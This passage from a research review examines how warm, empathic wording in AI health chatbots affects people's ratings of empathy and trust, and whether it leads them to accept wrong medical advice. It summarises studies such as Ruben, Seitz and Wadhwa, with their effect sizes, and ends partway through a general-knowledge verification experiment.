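| Personalized or active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Encouraging follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| Structure | 2.04 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Biomedical information | 2.07 | 1.51 | 1.28 |
| Non-judgmental language | 2.15 | 1.58 | 0.84 |
| Validation of feelings or concern | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
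| Psychosocial or emotional information | 1.65 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Praise for seeking help | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.66 |
| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |
| Medical jargon | 1.28 | 1.28 | −0.01 |
| Directive language | 1.58 | 1.78 | −0.32 |

The physicians mainly seemed hurried, while ChatGPT's answers showed more signs of attention, such as repeating details the patient had given, and set out what to do next. These differences were larger than those in the features most people would call empathic, such as validation ("It's understandable that you're feeling anxious") and reassurance. Length probably explains some of this, since a long answer has room for more of almost everything. It can't explain all of it, because ChatGPT's answers contained no more jargon than the physicians' and gave fewer orders.

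Ruben and colleagues grouped the features that tended to occur together and tested which groups predicted empathy ratings, because a feature can be more common in ChatGPT's answers without influencing readers. Among ChatGPT's answers, ratings rose with a group that included validation, reassurance, active listening and praise, and with a second group made up of collaborative, unhurried language. Biomedical information and jargon formed a separate group, which didn't significantly predict empathy ratings. Among the physicians' answers, the validating group also predicted ratings, as did clear structure with an invitation to follow up.

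These groups accounted for 62% of the variation in empathy ratings of the physicians' answers but only 22% for ChatGPT's. One likely reason is that ratings of ChatGPT's answers varied less from question to question, which left less to explain. Both results are only correlations.

### Is there a halo effect?

Trust, quality and liking all followed the same pattern as empathy, as we would expect from a halo effect, in which one good impression colours other judgements. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, after noticing that army officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique and leadership agreed too closely to be separate judgements. Similarly, a reader of health advice who likes a writer for acknowledging their anxiety might also rate the medical information more highly.

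Ruben and colleagues' results don't prove that this happened, because ChatGPT's answers were not only kinder than the physicians' but also contained more biomedical information, had a clearer structure and more often told the patient how to follow up. A reader who ignored the tone would still have had good reasons to rate them higher for quality and to trust them more. The influence could even run the other way, if readers take a thorough explanation as a sign that the writer cares. The researchers looked for predictors of empathy but not of trust, so we can't tell whether trust depended more on the validation or on the biomedical content. They also didn't assess whether the answers were correct, so we don't know whether the extra trust was deserved.

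### The template in model-written empathy

Chatbots tend to express empathy in the same way every time. Gueorguieva and colleagues divided replies to people seeking emotional support into ten tactics, including validation, paraphrasing, advice, questions and self-disclosure, and found that the tactics followed a recurring sequence. The model may begin with an expression of emotion such as "I'm so sorry to hear that". It then alternates between paraphrasing the person's situation and validating their feelings, sometimes adds encouragement, and moves on to advice and information. After that it alternates between validation or encouragement and more advice. The warm reply about the swollen calf opens in much the same way, with "I'm sorry" followed by "it makes sense that you'd want to check".

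In the first of two studies, this template fitted 83% to 90% of replies from GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and covered at least 85% of the text in those it fitted. It fitted 40% of the replies from freelance writers with a psychology background. Since the researchers had developed the template on these replies, they tested it again on answers to 1,000 other Reddit posts. It fitted 60% to 83% of the replies from three newer models, but 6% of the most popular replies by Reddit users.

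The human writers also did things that the models almost never did. In the first study, freelancers mentioned a similar experience of their own in 17% of their replies, and in the second, Reddit users did so in 68%. None of the models in the first study did this, and they rarely asked questions. GPT-4 Turbo asked one in 6% of its replies. A good listener would probably ask more often, and in medicine a question can be the safest reply because the answer may change the advice.

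Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the template explains why people like model-written empathy. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by giving readers the same reply with and without the template.

In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, Burns, Bice and colleagues found a similar pattern in health answers. They took 100 questions from iCliniq, a website where people pay to consult physicians, and put them to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Gemini 2.0 Flash in May 2025. Two of the researchers classified the emotion in each sentence. Most sentences had none, and neutral, factual content dominated all 100 physicians' answers and 99 of the 100 from each chatbot. But the chatbots usually opened by acknowledging the person's situation and closed with a summary and another emotional appeal.

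| | Physicians | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with compassion as the second most common category | 57 | 80 | 51 |
| Answers with fear as the second most common category | 10 | 11 | 33 |
| Answers with no second category | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean length in words | 194 | 477 | 889 |
| US school grade needed to read the answer | 9.2 | 9.9 | 11.3 |

Burns and colleagues report no significant difference between the chatbots and the physicians in how often compassion ranked second. They conclude that the chatbots' advantage in earlier studies comes from how chatbots word their compassion. Physicians typically wrote "I understand your concern", while a chatbot would write "It's completely understandable that you're feeling lost and frustrated". The chatbot's sentence names particular feelings, so it looks less formulaic, although it is formulaic too.

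The finding about frequency is less secure than the one about wording. For technical reasons, the researchers excluded the 13 questions on which the physician's answer was entirely neutral, which were the cases where physicians showed the least compassion. With 80 answers against 57, ChatGPT may well have expressed compassion more often as well as more vividly. Fear was the second-ranked emotion in a third of Gemini's answers, so emotional language is not always soothing.

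### What people value in a health chatbot's answer

People say they value accuracy more than warmth in a medical chatbot. For *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, Huang, Cecil and colleagues surveyed 191 Americans who were caring for children. Before seeing any answers, the caregivers rated the importance of eight qualities. More than 80% rated accuracy and credibility high or very high, while nearly half rated empathy or warmth low or very low.

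Each caregiver then read six GPT-4o answers to questions about children's infections. To vary the answers, the researchers had prompted the model to write in four styles (brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic). The caregivers rated each answer on the eight qualities and on overall satisfaction, and the researchers calculated how strongly each quality predicted satisfaction with the other seven held constant.

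| Quality | Odds ratio for higher satisfaction, per extra point |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.53 |
| Thoroughness | 2.15 |
| Accuracy | 1.81 |
| Readability and style | 1.75 |
| Credibility | 1.52 |
| Empathy or warmth | 1.48 |
| Clarity | 1.45 |
| Comprehensiveness | 1.05 (not significant) |

An extra point for usefulness multiplied the odds of a higher satisfaction rating by about 2.5. An extra point for warmth multiplied them by about 1.5, roughly the same as for credibility, which caregivers had put near the top of their list. People may be poor judges of how much a kind tone affects them. These are again correlations between ratings that the same person gave to the same answer, so a halo effect could have inflated any of them. "Accuracy" here also means how accurate an answer seemed to the caregivers, who could not check it.

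The caregivers disagreed about warmth more than about any other quality. Some found it reassuring, especially when the problem was alarming. Others found it patronizing or fake, and 18 of them rejected any show of empathy from an AI. One of the 18 wrote that it "makes me distrust the information", and didn't want an AI in an emergency "sounding more like a friend at a kitchen table". An experiment that reports only the average effect of a warm tone could miss both reactions if they cancel out.

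People also disagreed about length. Excessive length was the most common complaint, appearing in 120 of the 415 negative comments, but 116 were about too little detail. Huang and colleagues found that people who wanted more detail often wanted something specific, such as a next step or a list of symptoms that would mean they should see a doctor. Someone reading calmly online may take a long answer as a sign of care, but a parent with a feverish child may just want to know whether to go to hospital.

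### What changes when people think an AI wrote the answer

The studies so far in this section mostly compared different texts. Researchers can measure the effect of supposed authorship alone by giving everyone the same text and changing only the stated author. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, did this with 2,280 people in two experiments. Participants read four exchanges in which a patient asked about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux. The label attributed the advice to a physician, an AI, or a physician working with an AI. ChatGPT had drafted all the advice and a physician had edited and checked it, so only the third label was accurate.

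In the first experiment, people rated advice labelled as an AI's as less empathetic (d = 0.27) and less reliable (d = 0.28) than the same advice labelled as a physician's. The second experiment, with a representative British sample, gave similar results, and people were also less willing to follow the advice with the AI label (d of at least 0.31). People rated advice attributed to an AI and a physician together no higher for empathy or reliability than advice attributed to the AI alone.

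A physician who mentions using AI, even in passing, may seem less caring and less trustworthy. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician who either did or didn't mention using AI. Rated empathy fell from 4.00 to 3.80 and trustworthiness from 3.88 to 3.66 when the physician mentioned using AI only for administrative work, which has no obvious bearing on how much a doctor cares.

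The label Reis and colleagues used did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand. They point out that a halo effect would tend to lower every rating, so the label must have had a more selective effect. This is reasonable evidence against a general dislike of anything marked "AI", but weaker evidence against halos in general, because readers can judge directly whether a paragraph is easy to follow, whereas they have to guess at its reliability and may rely on other impressions to do so.

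The effect extends to people's views of the adviser. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) told 1,502 American adults that advice came from a human nurse, a specially trained "AI nurse" or ChatGPT.

| Rating | Human nurse | "AI nurse" | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Whether the patient should take it (1 to 4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
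| Competence of the source (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| Benevolence of the source (1 to 7) | 5.39 | 4.76 | 4.81 |

The credibility and "take it" figures come from two scenarios, one about diet and cholesterol and the other about chest pain. People considered the human nurse more competent and better intentioned, judgments close to competence and warmth. Calling the AI a nurse and describing its medical training made no significant difference on average, but the more sceptical people were of doctors, the more competent they thought the AI nurse (r = 0.18). This correlation did not appear for ChatGPT.

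Landrum and colleagues also varied whether the advice was what most people would expect. All of it was meant to be accurate, but the unexpected version endorsed full-fat dairy for someone with high cholesterol, or said that the chest pain was probably acid reflux. People rated expected advice 0.34 points higher for credibility, about the same as the difference between the nurse and the AIs. Expectation mattered more than the source when people rated whether the patient should take the advice (0.28 points against about 0.15). So an AI label has a fairly minor influence compared with what the advice recommends. People may also reject accurate advice from any source because it surprises them.

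### Which kinds of empathy lose most under an AI label

In nine studies reported in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) had 6,282 participants describe an emotional situation of their own. Every participant received a reply written by an AI but labeled as coming from either a human or an AI. People found the "human" replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The difference persisted when the researchers varied the reply's length, the delay before it arrived and the model that wrote it. It came mainly from replies that emphasized caring about the person and sharing their feelings.

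Readers may judge an expression of sympathy differently from a sentence that shows attention to what they said. "I'm so sorry you're going through this" implies that somebody is sorry, which a reader may not believe of a machine. "You've had this pain since the flight" implies only that the writer has taken in the facts, which is just as true when the writer is a chatbot.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found a weaker label effect for advice to people facing a breakup. In their first experiment, with 641 people, the label had no significant effect on any rating. GPT-4's advice was rated higher than human advice on overall quality, recognizing feelings and motivation to help, but not on seeming to share the person's feelings. Many participants had forgotten the label, so in the second experiment the researchers repeated it on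 every page and added an icon of a robot or a person. The AI label then lowered ratings of overall quality (3.60 against 3.91) and shared feeling (3.08 against 3.41). The researchers used a strict threshold for significance (p < .01), and the label's effects on motivation to help (p = .012) and recognizing feelings (p = .04) would have been significant at the usual one. The results suggest that a label can affect ratings when people notice it, but that they easily overlook it.

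Sometimes readers form their own ideas about who wrote something. In Rubin and colleagues' studies, people who suspected that AI had helped with a "human" reply found it less empathic. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, mental health clinicians guessed who had written psychological advice about as accurately as chance, but gave better ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. A clinician who thinks some advice is excellent may conclude that an expert wrote it, so neither result should be read as a pure label effect.

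### When warm wording and an AI label pull in opposite directions

The wording of AI replies raises empathy ratings, while an AI label lowers them. *AI-Generated Empathy* calls these "dueling effects". Which effect is stronger depends on how much the texts differ. When everyone reads the same text, as in the studies by Reis and Rubin and their colleagues, only the label can affect the ratings, so replies labeled as human score higher. When people compare a long, attentive chatbot answer with a short reply from a busy physician, the wording usually matters more. Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that people rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones even when they knew who wrote them.

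In Ruben and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's answers averaged 3.58 for trust and the physicians' averaged 3.12 when both were labelled correctly. ChatGPT's wording raised trust by 0.82 points and the AI label lowered it by 0.36, so the label cancelled less than half of ChatGPT's advantage from wording. For empathy, it cancelled about 30%.

The label also did not weaken the effect of the wording. ChatGPT's answers had the same 0.82-point lead in trust whether people thought they were reading a chatbot or a physician. If some of that lead comes from warmth, telling people that they are talking to an AI would lower their trust overall but leave them just as responsive to a kind tone. The same would then hold for ChatGPT users, who already know that it is an AI.

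*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports that people can prefer empathy from a human even when they rate an AI's empathy more highly. A high rating for a chatbot's kindness therefore doesn't mean that people would choose the chatbot if a person were available. They may not have that choice at night or when the wait for an appointment is six weeks.

It is unclear whether an AI label makes people more careful or just more reluctant. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), one participant said that the label "makes me trust it less and view the information more critically", while another said it made no difference. Viewing information more critically could improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad (sensitivity, d'), whereas trusting it less would only raise their threshold for accepting it (c).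 Reis and colleagues can't distinguish these effects because a physician had checked all the advice in their study. That advice was sound, so people who acted on their reluctance to follow it would be underrelying on it.

Believing that advice came from an AI may not change what people do with it. Reis and colleagues offered participants a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the advice, and 18.5% saved it when they believed the adviser was an AI, against 19.3% when they believed it was a physician. But saving a link is easy and doesn't commit anyone to following medical advice. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* provides a better test of acceptance, using political messages. The AI-written messages shifted people's support for various policies by almost 10 points out of 100. Nearly 95% of those who saw an AI label believed it, but their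 support shifted only about one point less than that of people who saw a human label, a difference that was not statistically significant.

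## Whether a warm tone raises trust when the medical content is the same

In Ruben and colleagues' study, people trusted ChatGPT's answers more than physicians' answers, but ChatGPT's were also fuller and better organized. To isolate the effect of tone, researchers have to compare the same medical advice with and without empathic lines. The few health experiments that come close to this have conflicting results.

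### The same assessment with and without empathic lines

*Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots* (Seitz, 2024) found that empathic lines made a chatbot seem warmer but had no detectable overall effect on trust. In the first of three experiments, 355 people with an average age of 26 imagined having chest pain that spread to their arms and got worse when they breathed or moved. They described these symptoms to a scripted chatbot on a mock health website. It gave everyone the same assessment, that 7 in 10 patients with these symptoms have muscular tension, 2 in 10 have a problem in the upper spine and fewer than 1 in 10 are having a heart attack.

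Seitz randomly assigned people to a version with no empathic lines or to one of three versions that each added three or four:

- Feeling with the patient: "I can well understand your concerns."
- Feeling sorry for the patient: "I am sorry to hear that."
- Offering help: "I will give my best to help you."

Afterwards, people used seven-point scales to rate the chatbot's warmth, its authenticity (whether it seemed to be pretending or play-acting), their willingness to trust it and their intention to use it again. In the second experiment, 345 people used the same chatbot, but it had a man's name and a photograph of a physician. In the third, 361 people watched a video of nearly the same text chat, but a human physician gave the replies.

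| | No empathic lines | Feeling with | Feeling sorry | Offering help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, plain chatbot | 4.22 | 4.91 | 4.94 | 4.78 |
| Warmth, chatbot with name and photo | 4.57 | 5.06 | 4.96 | 5.03 |
| Warmth, human physician | 5.17 | 5.59 | 5.71 | 5.54 |
| Authenticity, plain chatbot | 5.45 | 4.42 | 4.55 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity, chatbot with name and photo | 4.97 | 4.19 | 4.22 | 4.82 |
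| Authenticity, human physician | 5.08 | 5.20 | 4.96 | 5.02 |

All three kinds of line raised perceived warmth by roughly half a point. But when the chatbot claimed to understand or to feel sorry, its perceived authenticity fell by 0.75 to 1 point. Offering help lowered authenticity by about half a point in the first experiment and made no significant difference in the second. None of the lines made the human physician seem less authentic. In an earlier experiment with 403 people and five diagnosis chatbots, Seitz also found that emotional lines made a chatbot seem more like a social presence but less authentic.

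The versions did not differ significantly in trust or intention to use in any of the three experiments. Seitz attributes this to two effects that cancel out, based on a mediation analysis, which estimates an effect in steps. In the first experiment, the "feeling with" lines raised warmth by 0.68 points, and each extra point of warmth went with 0.36 points more trust, which gives a gain of 0.24 points. The same lines lowered authenticity by 1.02 points, and each extra point of authenticity went with 0.28 points more trust, which gives a loss of 0.29 points.

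This explanation fits the plain chatbot well, but not the human physician, whose empathic lines raised warmth without lowering authenticity. For the physician, the same calculation predicts 0.2 to 0.3 points more trust, but the four groups' trust scores were closer together than chance alone would usually make them (F = 0.199). With about 90 people per version, the experiment could have missed a gain that small, but nothing in the data suggests there was one.

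People who read the empathic lines in these experiments did not, on the whole, trust the chatbot significantly more. Other researchers still sometimes cite the experiments as evidence that empathy increases trust. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *Empathy Cuts Both Ways in Clinical AI*, write that Seitz found increases in warmth, trust and intention to use. Seitz's abstract is easy to read this way because it says that empathy "enhances perceived warmth resulting in higher trust", which describes only the positive half of the mediation analysis.

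Kim, Kim and Chung (2026), in *Does AI-Driven Empathy Work in Healthcare Marketing?*, compared a health chatbot that expressed no empathy with versions that expressed cognitive empathy (understanding what someone feels) or affective empathy (sharing the feeling). They found a similar loss of perceived authenticity with affective empathy, and this loss lowered people's satisfaction and their intentions to follow the chatbot and use it again. With a stigmatized illness, people responded best to no empathy, perhaps because someone who expects to be judged is relieved when a machine doesn't react. With other illnesses, cognitive empathy worked better.

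Some patients have the same reaction outside experiments. *More than Decision Support* (2026), a diary study of patients who used language models while seeking care, reports that formulaic replies seemed insincere to some of them and reduced their trust. One patient said that the model "just repeats the same lines to everyone". An experiment with a single conversation may underestimate this problem, because phrases like "I'm so sorry to hear that" probably sound less sincere with repetition.

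### Experiments in which trust rose

*Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses* (Ouyang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a very large effect of tone on trust. In the study, 80 students in Shenzhen viewed 18 still images of a medical chatbot's screen. The chatbot's avatar was a photograph of a woman, a cartoon person or an abstract icon. Half the images showed neutral replies. The other half showed replies that gave the same medical information but also named the reader's worry, called it understandable and offered support.

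After each screen, the students rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the chatbot and how strongly they intended to use it. Empathic replies raised both ratings, with a partial eta squared of 0.741 for trust and 0.750 for intention. The avatar had a larger effect on trust (0.902), and empathic replies raised trust slightly more when the avatar looked human.

Partial eta squared compares an effect with the noise left over, so these figures don't mean that kind wording accounts for three quarters of people's trust. This experiment had little noise because each student rated every version and the researchers averaged three screens of each type. The students also saw both tones repeatedly, so they could easily guess what the experiment was about. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), who study trust in online health information, cite earlier warnings that people may adjust their trust ratings to look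 good. In Seitz's experiments, each person saw only one version, which is closer to using a chatbot at home.

Ouyang and colleagues also used more strongly empathic wording than Seitz. In a pilot test, their empathic replies scored about 2.5 points higher for perceived empathy than their neutral ones (5.09 against 2.61), while Seitz's lines added only about one point in a similar test. Stronger wording may raise trust where a few stock phrases don't, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

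Eye-tracking glasses showed that the students looked at the conversation for longer when the replies were empathic. The researchers interpret this as engagement, but the empathic replies were also longer. The students spent less time on the text when the avatar was a photograph than when it was an icon. In interviews, some said that a less human-looking chatbot made them want to check whether its information was sufficient and well founded. If a realistic face makes people read medical advice less carefully, that could matter as much for overtrust as the higher ratings.

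Politeness may help too. In *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design*, Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues (2026) tested a scripted chatbot that invited Black women in the United States, aged 40 to 74, to book breast cancer screening. Each woman saw an animated preview of one version. The chatbot appeared as a doctor or a breast cancer survivor and used polite questions ("would you like…?") or direct commands, except in a neutral control version with no persona. The researchers measured trust with seven items on a five-point scale, and intention to use the chatbot with one item.

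The polite doctor persona did best on both measures, although the researchers had expected direct wording to work better. It also had a name, a face and a medical title, so tone alone may not explain its advantage over the control. Some women found the personas patronizing or stereotyped.

### When the explanation changes along with the tone

Zhang, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion-Adaptive Large Language Model–Driven Clinical Decision Support*, tested a system meant for clinicians instead of patients. It predicts from phone and Fitbit data whether someone is intoxicated with cannabis, and explains the prediction in a chat. The basic version used standard GPT-4. The empathic version inferred the user's emotions from a webcam and what they typed, and added a GPT-4 model fine-tuned on motivational interviewing, a supportive style of counselling. When a user seemed stressed or unsure,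 it gave more supportive and more detailed explanations, step by step.

All 33 participants used both versions. Most were students, and only four were clinicians or other medical experts. On 10-point scales, they rated the empathic version's trustworthiness 7.85 on average and the basic version's 5.91, a gap of about 0.93 standard deviations of the participants' difference scores. They also rated the empathic version clearer, at 8.09 versus 6.39.

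The underlying predictions were the same, but the empathic version's explanations differed in structure and level of detail as well as tone, so people may have trusted it more because they understood it better. A halo effect could partly explain why they also preferred it on all 20 questions, including one about response time, even though it had more processing to do.

Several users complained that the adaptation changed the focus of an answer or made it less specific. Some replies were so supportive that they failed to address the clinical question directly, and one participant said that sentiment affected the output "by a large margin". Any experiment that asks a language model to "be warmer" has this practical problem, because the model may change the advice as well as the tone. Scripted lines like Seitz's avoid the problem but sound more canned.

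*EmoMed* (2026) describes a medical chatbot that adapts its replies to signs of anxiety, confusion or urgency. Users reported more empathy and clearer communication, but their trust in the chatbot's factual accuracy stayed about the same.

### Perceived empathy without extra trust

People can also come to see AI as more empathetic without trusting it more. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 52 people recruited at a Singapore university chatted with ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes a day over five days. They also spent five days writing a journal, and about half did this first.

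Participants rated AI's empathy at 67.8 out of 100 after the week of chatting, compared with 51.6 after the week of journaling (d = 0.74). Their trust in AI was almost the same, at 3.30 out of 5 after chatting and 3.25 after journaling (d = 0.08). In a Bayesian analysis, the trust result was about five and a half times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. Their ratings of AI's intelligence didn't change either.

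This is only indirect evidence about warm health advice. The study compared the chatbot with a journal instead of a neutral chatbot, let people choose their own topics, and measured trust in AI in general. Someone might put more trust in a particular friendly chatbot's advice about a sore throat without changing their mind about AI. The result does show that a rise in perceived empathy, even a fairly large one, doesn't necessarily come with a rise in trust.

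Competence seems to matter much more for trust than warmth does. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, mostly students, talk to Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, US history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships. For 58 of them, the researchers prompted the model to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in every combination. For the other 57, they varied cognitive and affective empathy in the same way. The table shows how many points each quality added on a seven-point scale between its minimal and maximal levels.

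| Quality | Trust | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.31 | Not significant |
| Warmth | 0.60 | 1.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Affective empathy | Not significant | 0.49 |

Warmth mainly made the chatbot seem more human, while competence made people trust it. Almost all of warmth's effect on trust came between the minimal and medium levels, with no significant increase from medium to maximal. This suggests that people trust a cold chatbot somewhat less, but that making a friendly one effusive adds little trust. The comparison between medium and maximal warmth is the relevant one for a company designing a health chatbot, since few would release a cold one.

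Warmth added about as much trust when the chatbot seemed incompetent as when it seemed competent (interaction p = .90). If people acted on that trust, we would expect warmth to make them more willing to accept advice, whether good or bad. But these were ratings of trust, not behavior, and only one of the four topics was related to health. The prompts also changed what the model wrote, not just its tone, so any medical content differed between conditions.

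### How warmth might lead to trust

Researchers have proposed at least four routes from a warm tone to trust, and the evidence for each is thin.

The most commonly proposed explanation is that people infer good intentions from kindness and trust advisers who mean well. Seitz's mediation analyses support this explanation better than any other, since people who found the chatbot warmer also trusted it more in all three experiments. However, Seitz measured warmth by asking whether the chatbot was warm, kind and friendly, which is not quite the same as asking whether it had the patient's interests at heart.

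A kind reply might also raise trust by making the situation feel less risky. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that acknowledging emotions makes a medical conversation less threatening, but they didn't measure this. In Seitz's first experiment, people who saw the chest pain as a greater threat to their health trusted the chatbot less (r = −0.24), but the perceived threat did not differ significantly between versions. This is some evidence against the explanation, but it concerns only the danger of the illness. Kind wording could still make relying on a chatbot feel safer.

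Feeling understood could plausibly raise trust, because cognitive empathy raised trust in Kadambi and colleagues' study and affective empathy didn't. But people may have trusted the chatbot more because it was more helpful. A chatbot that works out what someone is worried about can give a more relevant answer, and cognitive empathy also raised ratings of usefulness by 0.87 points. Ho and colleagues' participants also came to see AI as more understanding, but their trust barely changed.

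Warm wording could also help people take in the advice, especially if they are anxious. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this idea because trust rose together with ratings of how clear the explanations were, but they didn't test what people had understood. Sorin and Klang point out that better understanding should raise sensitivity (d'), whereas persuasion alone would shift only response bias (c). In their *Authors' Reply*, Bae, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who designed the system, agree that their experiment can't distinguish better understanding from persuasion.

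Even the evidence for an effect through good intentions is weak, because the mediation analysis relies partly on a correlation. Seitz randomly assigned the wording, so we can be fairly confident that it caused the difference in warmth. But the link between warmth and trust is only a correlation, because warmth itself was not randomly assigned and people rated both in the same questionnaire after the conversation. Someone who trusts the assessment may decide afterwards that the chatbot was friendly, and someone who likes health chatbots in general may give high ratings for both warmth and trust.

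In Seitz's experiments, the link between warmth and trust shrank when the analysis took account of people's general attitude to using health chatbots, from 0.36 to 0.22 in the first experiment and from 0.45 to 0.24 in the second. With the human physician, it shrank from 0.60 to 0.34 after a similar adjustment. Other traits that Seitz didn't measure could account for some of the remaining link.

A stronger test would directly vary the supposed cause, people's beliefs about the chatbot's intentions. Researchers could keep the wording identical and tell some people that a patients' charity runs the chatbot and others that a drug company does. If trust differed between the two groups, this would show that beliefs about intentions affect trust in a health chatbot. Researchers would still need to show that a friendly sentence changes those beliefs.

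### Ratings and intentions instead of decisions

None of these experiments recorded whether people followed medical advice. Some of Seitz's trust items come close, such as "I would not hesitate to follow the chatbot's advice", but the chest pain was imaginary, so agreeing carried no risk. Most of the intention ratings are even less direct. Ouyang and colleagues asked whether students planned to use the chatbot, and Langevin and colleagues asked whether women would book a mammogram through it. A person can intend to use a chatbot again and still check everything it tells them.

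The researchers also didn't vary whether the advice was correct. Bae and colleagues say their data therefore neither demonstrate nor rule out overreliance caused by empathy. In Seitz's scenario, chest pain spreads to the arms, which can be a sign of a heart attack, and the chatbot told everyone that muscular tension was by far the most likely cause. The experiment had no correct answer, so it also can't show whether people's trust in that assessment was justified. Sorin and Klang propose testing both correct and wrong advice in neutral and empathic wording.

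## Whether a warm tone makes wrong advice harder to reject

Nobody appears to have published a health experiment that gives people both correct and wrong advice and varies only the warmth of the wording, although a limited search may have missed one. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) compared 18 studies of how people respond to fallible AI systems. One of the studies varied politeness, and none varied warmth or empathy. Most of the evidence comes from a health experiment that changed more than the tone, and from experiments on other topics, whose results conflict.

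### A health chatbot that sounds like a colleague

In the closest health experiment, *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025) tested 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, in August 2024. These workers, known as ASHAs, advise households on pregnancy, newborns and vaccination. Each worker read four mocked-up WhatsApp exchanges with a chatbot and said whether she would follow its advice. About half of the advice was wrong.

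The researchers wrote each piece of advice in four ways. One question was what a worker should do when a pregnant woman wants to give birth in a health facility but her family objects. The correct advice was to keep counselling the family, and the wrong advice was to stop. The wrong advice took these forms:

- A neutral chatbot told the worker to stop persuading the family.
- A chatbot that quoted statistics claimed that 81% of health workers in the area stop counselling in this situation.
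- A friendly chatbot told the story of a colleague at the same health centre who had stopped.
- An official chatbot attributed the advice to the state health department's guidelines.

Some questions, such as when to give a vaccine, had a clear answer in the workers' training. Others, like the one about the family, had an official answer that is hard to apply in practice. The table shows how often workers said they would follow the advice.

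| Chatbot | Clear question, correct advice | Clear question, wrong advice | Difficult question, correct advice | Difficult question, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 81.8% | 55.6% | 85.7% | 53.3% |
| Statistics | 86.7% | 57.1% | 71.4% | 80.0% |
| Friendly colleague | 75.0% | 90.0% | 93.8% | 100% |
| Health department | 90.5% | 9.1% | 88.9% | 7.1% |

Each percentage rests on only 11 to 21 decisions, so the counts here combine the two kinds of question. Workers accepted wrong advice from the friendly chatbot in 34 of 36 cases, compared with 18 of 33 for the neutral one. They accepted correct advice about equally often (24 of 28 cases for the friendly chatbot and 21 of 25 for the neutral one). Workers seem to have stopped telling the friendly chatbot's good advice from its bad, since a general readiness to agree should also have made them accept more of its correct advice. The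 rise in acceptance of wrong advice was statistically significant (p = .025), but the decline in telling good advice from bad was not (p = .095).

These findings should not be attributed to warmth alone. Wadhwa and colleagues describe the friendly chatbot's tone as warm and conversational, but its answers also reported what a colleague had done, which is a reason to believe the advice. One worker who read wrong vaccine advice thought it might be "some new update I hadn't been trained on", because another health worker had supposedly said the same. A sympathetic reply such as "I'm sorry, that sounds really uncomfortable" offers no such evidence. Tone may still have contributed. Another worker said that when the chatbot confirmed something "in a friendly way, I didn't stop to think".

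Workers rejected nearly all of the health department chatbot's wrong advice. Several said that its official style reminded them of their training and made them slow down. A simpler explanation may be that the questions came from the government's training material. Workers who know what the department teaches can easily catch a false claim about its guidelines, but patients usually can't, so we shouldn't conclude that patients would be safer with a stern chatbot.

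The workers also compared the chatbots side by side. They preferred the friendly chatbot in 53 of its 61 comparisons and the health department's in 11. They accepted mistakes most often from the chatbot they liked best and caught the mistakes of the one they liked least. This is a good reason not to choose a health chatbot's manner by asking users what they like.

*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) also varied accuracy and tone in health advice, but compared confident with tentative wording. Its 115 participants saw 15 chatbot replies about problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. Between 11% and 36% of them agreed that each of the five wrong replies was accurate. People can evidently catch many errors for themselves, at least when a chatbot makes a claim as crude as "Heartburn is never dangerous". A warm tone could do harm by making people less critical.

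### More agreement with a warm chatbot

The most direct test of warmth used general-knowledge questions instead of health questions. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each chosen because it had a tempting wrong answer, and displayed a chatbot's answer beside each one. For example, they asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The correct answer is a tigress from Champawat in India, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito.

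Each participant saw three correct and three wrong answers. The researchers randomized which questions were answered wrongly and whether each participant used a neutral or a warm chatbot for the whole experiment. To keep the content the same, they had a model rewrite the neutral answers in a warm style. The warm versions opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and closed by offering to explore the topic further.

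People could question the chatbot, click a web search button or use any other website, including other chatbots. This freedom makes the experiment more realistic than most, since someone who asks ChatGPT about a sore calf can also look it up elsewhere. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited during the experiment.

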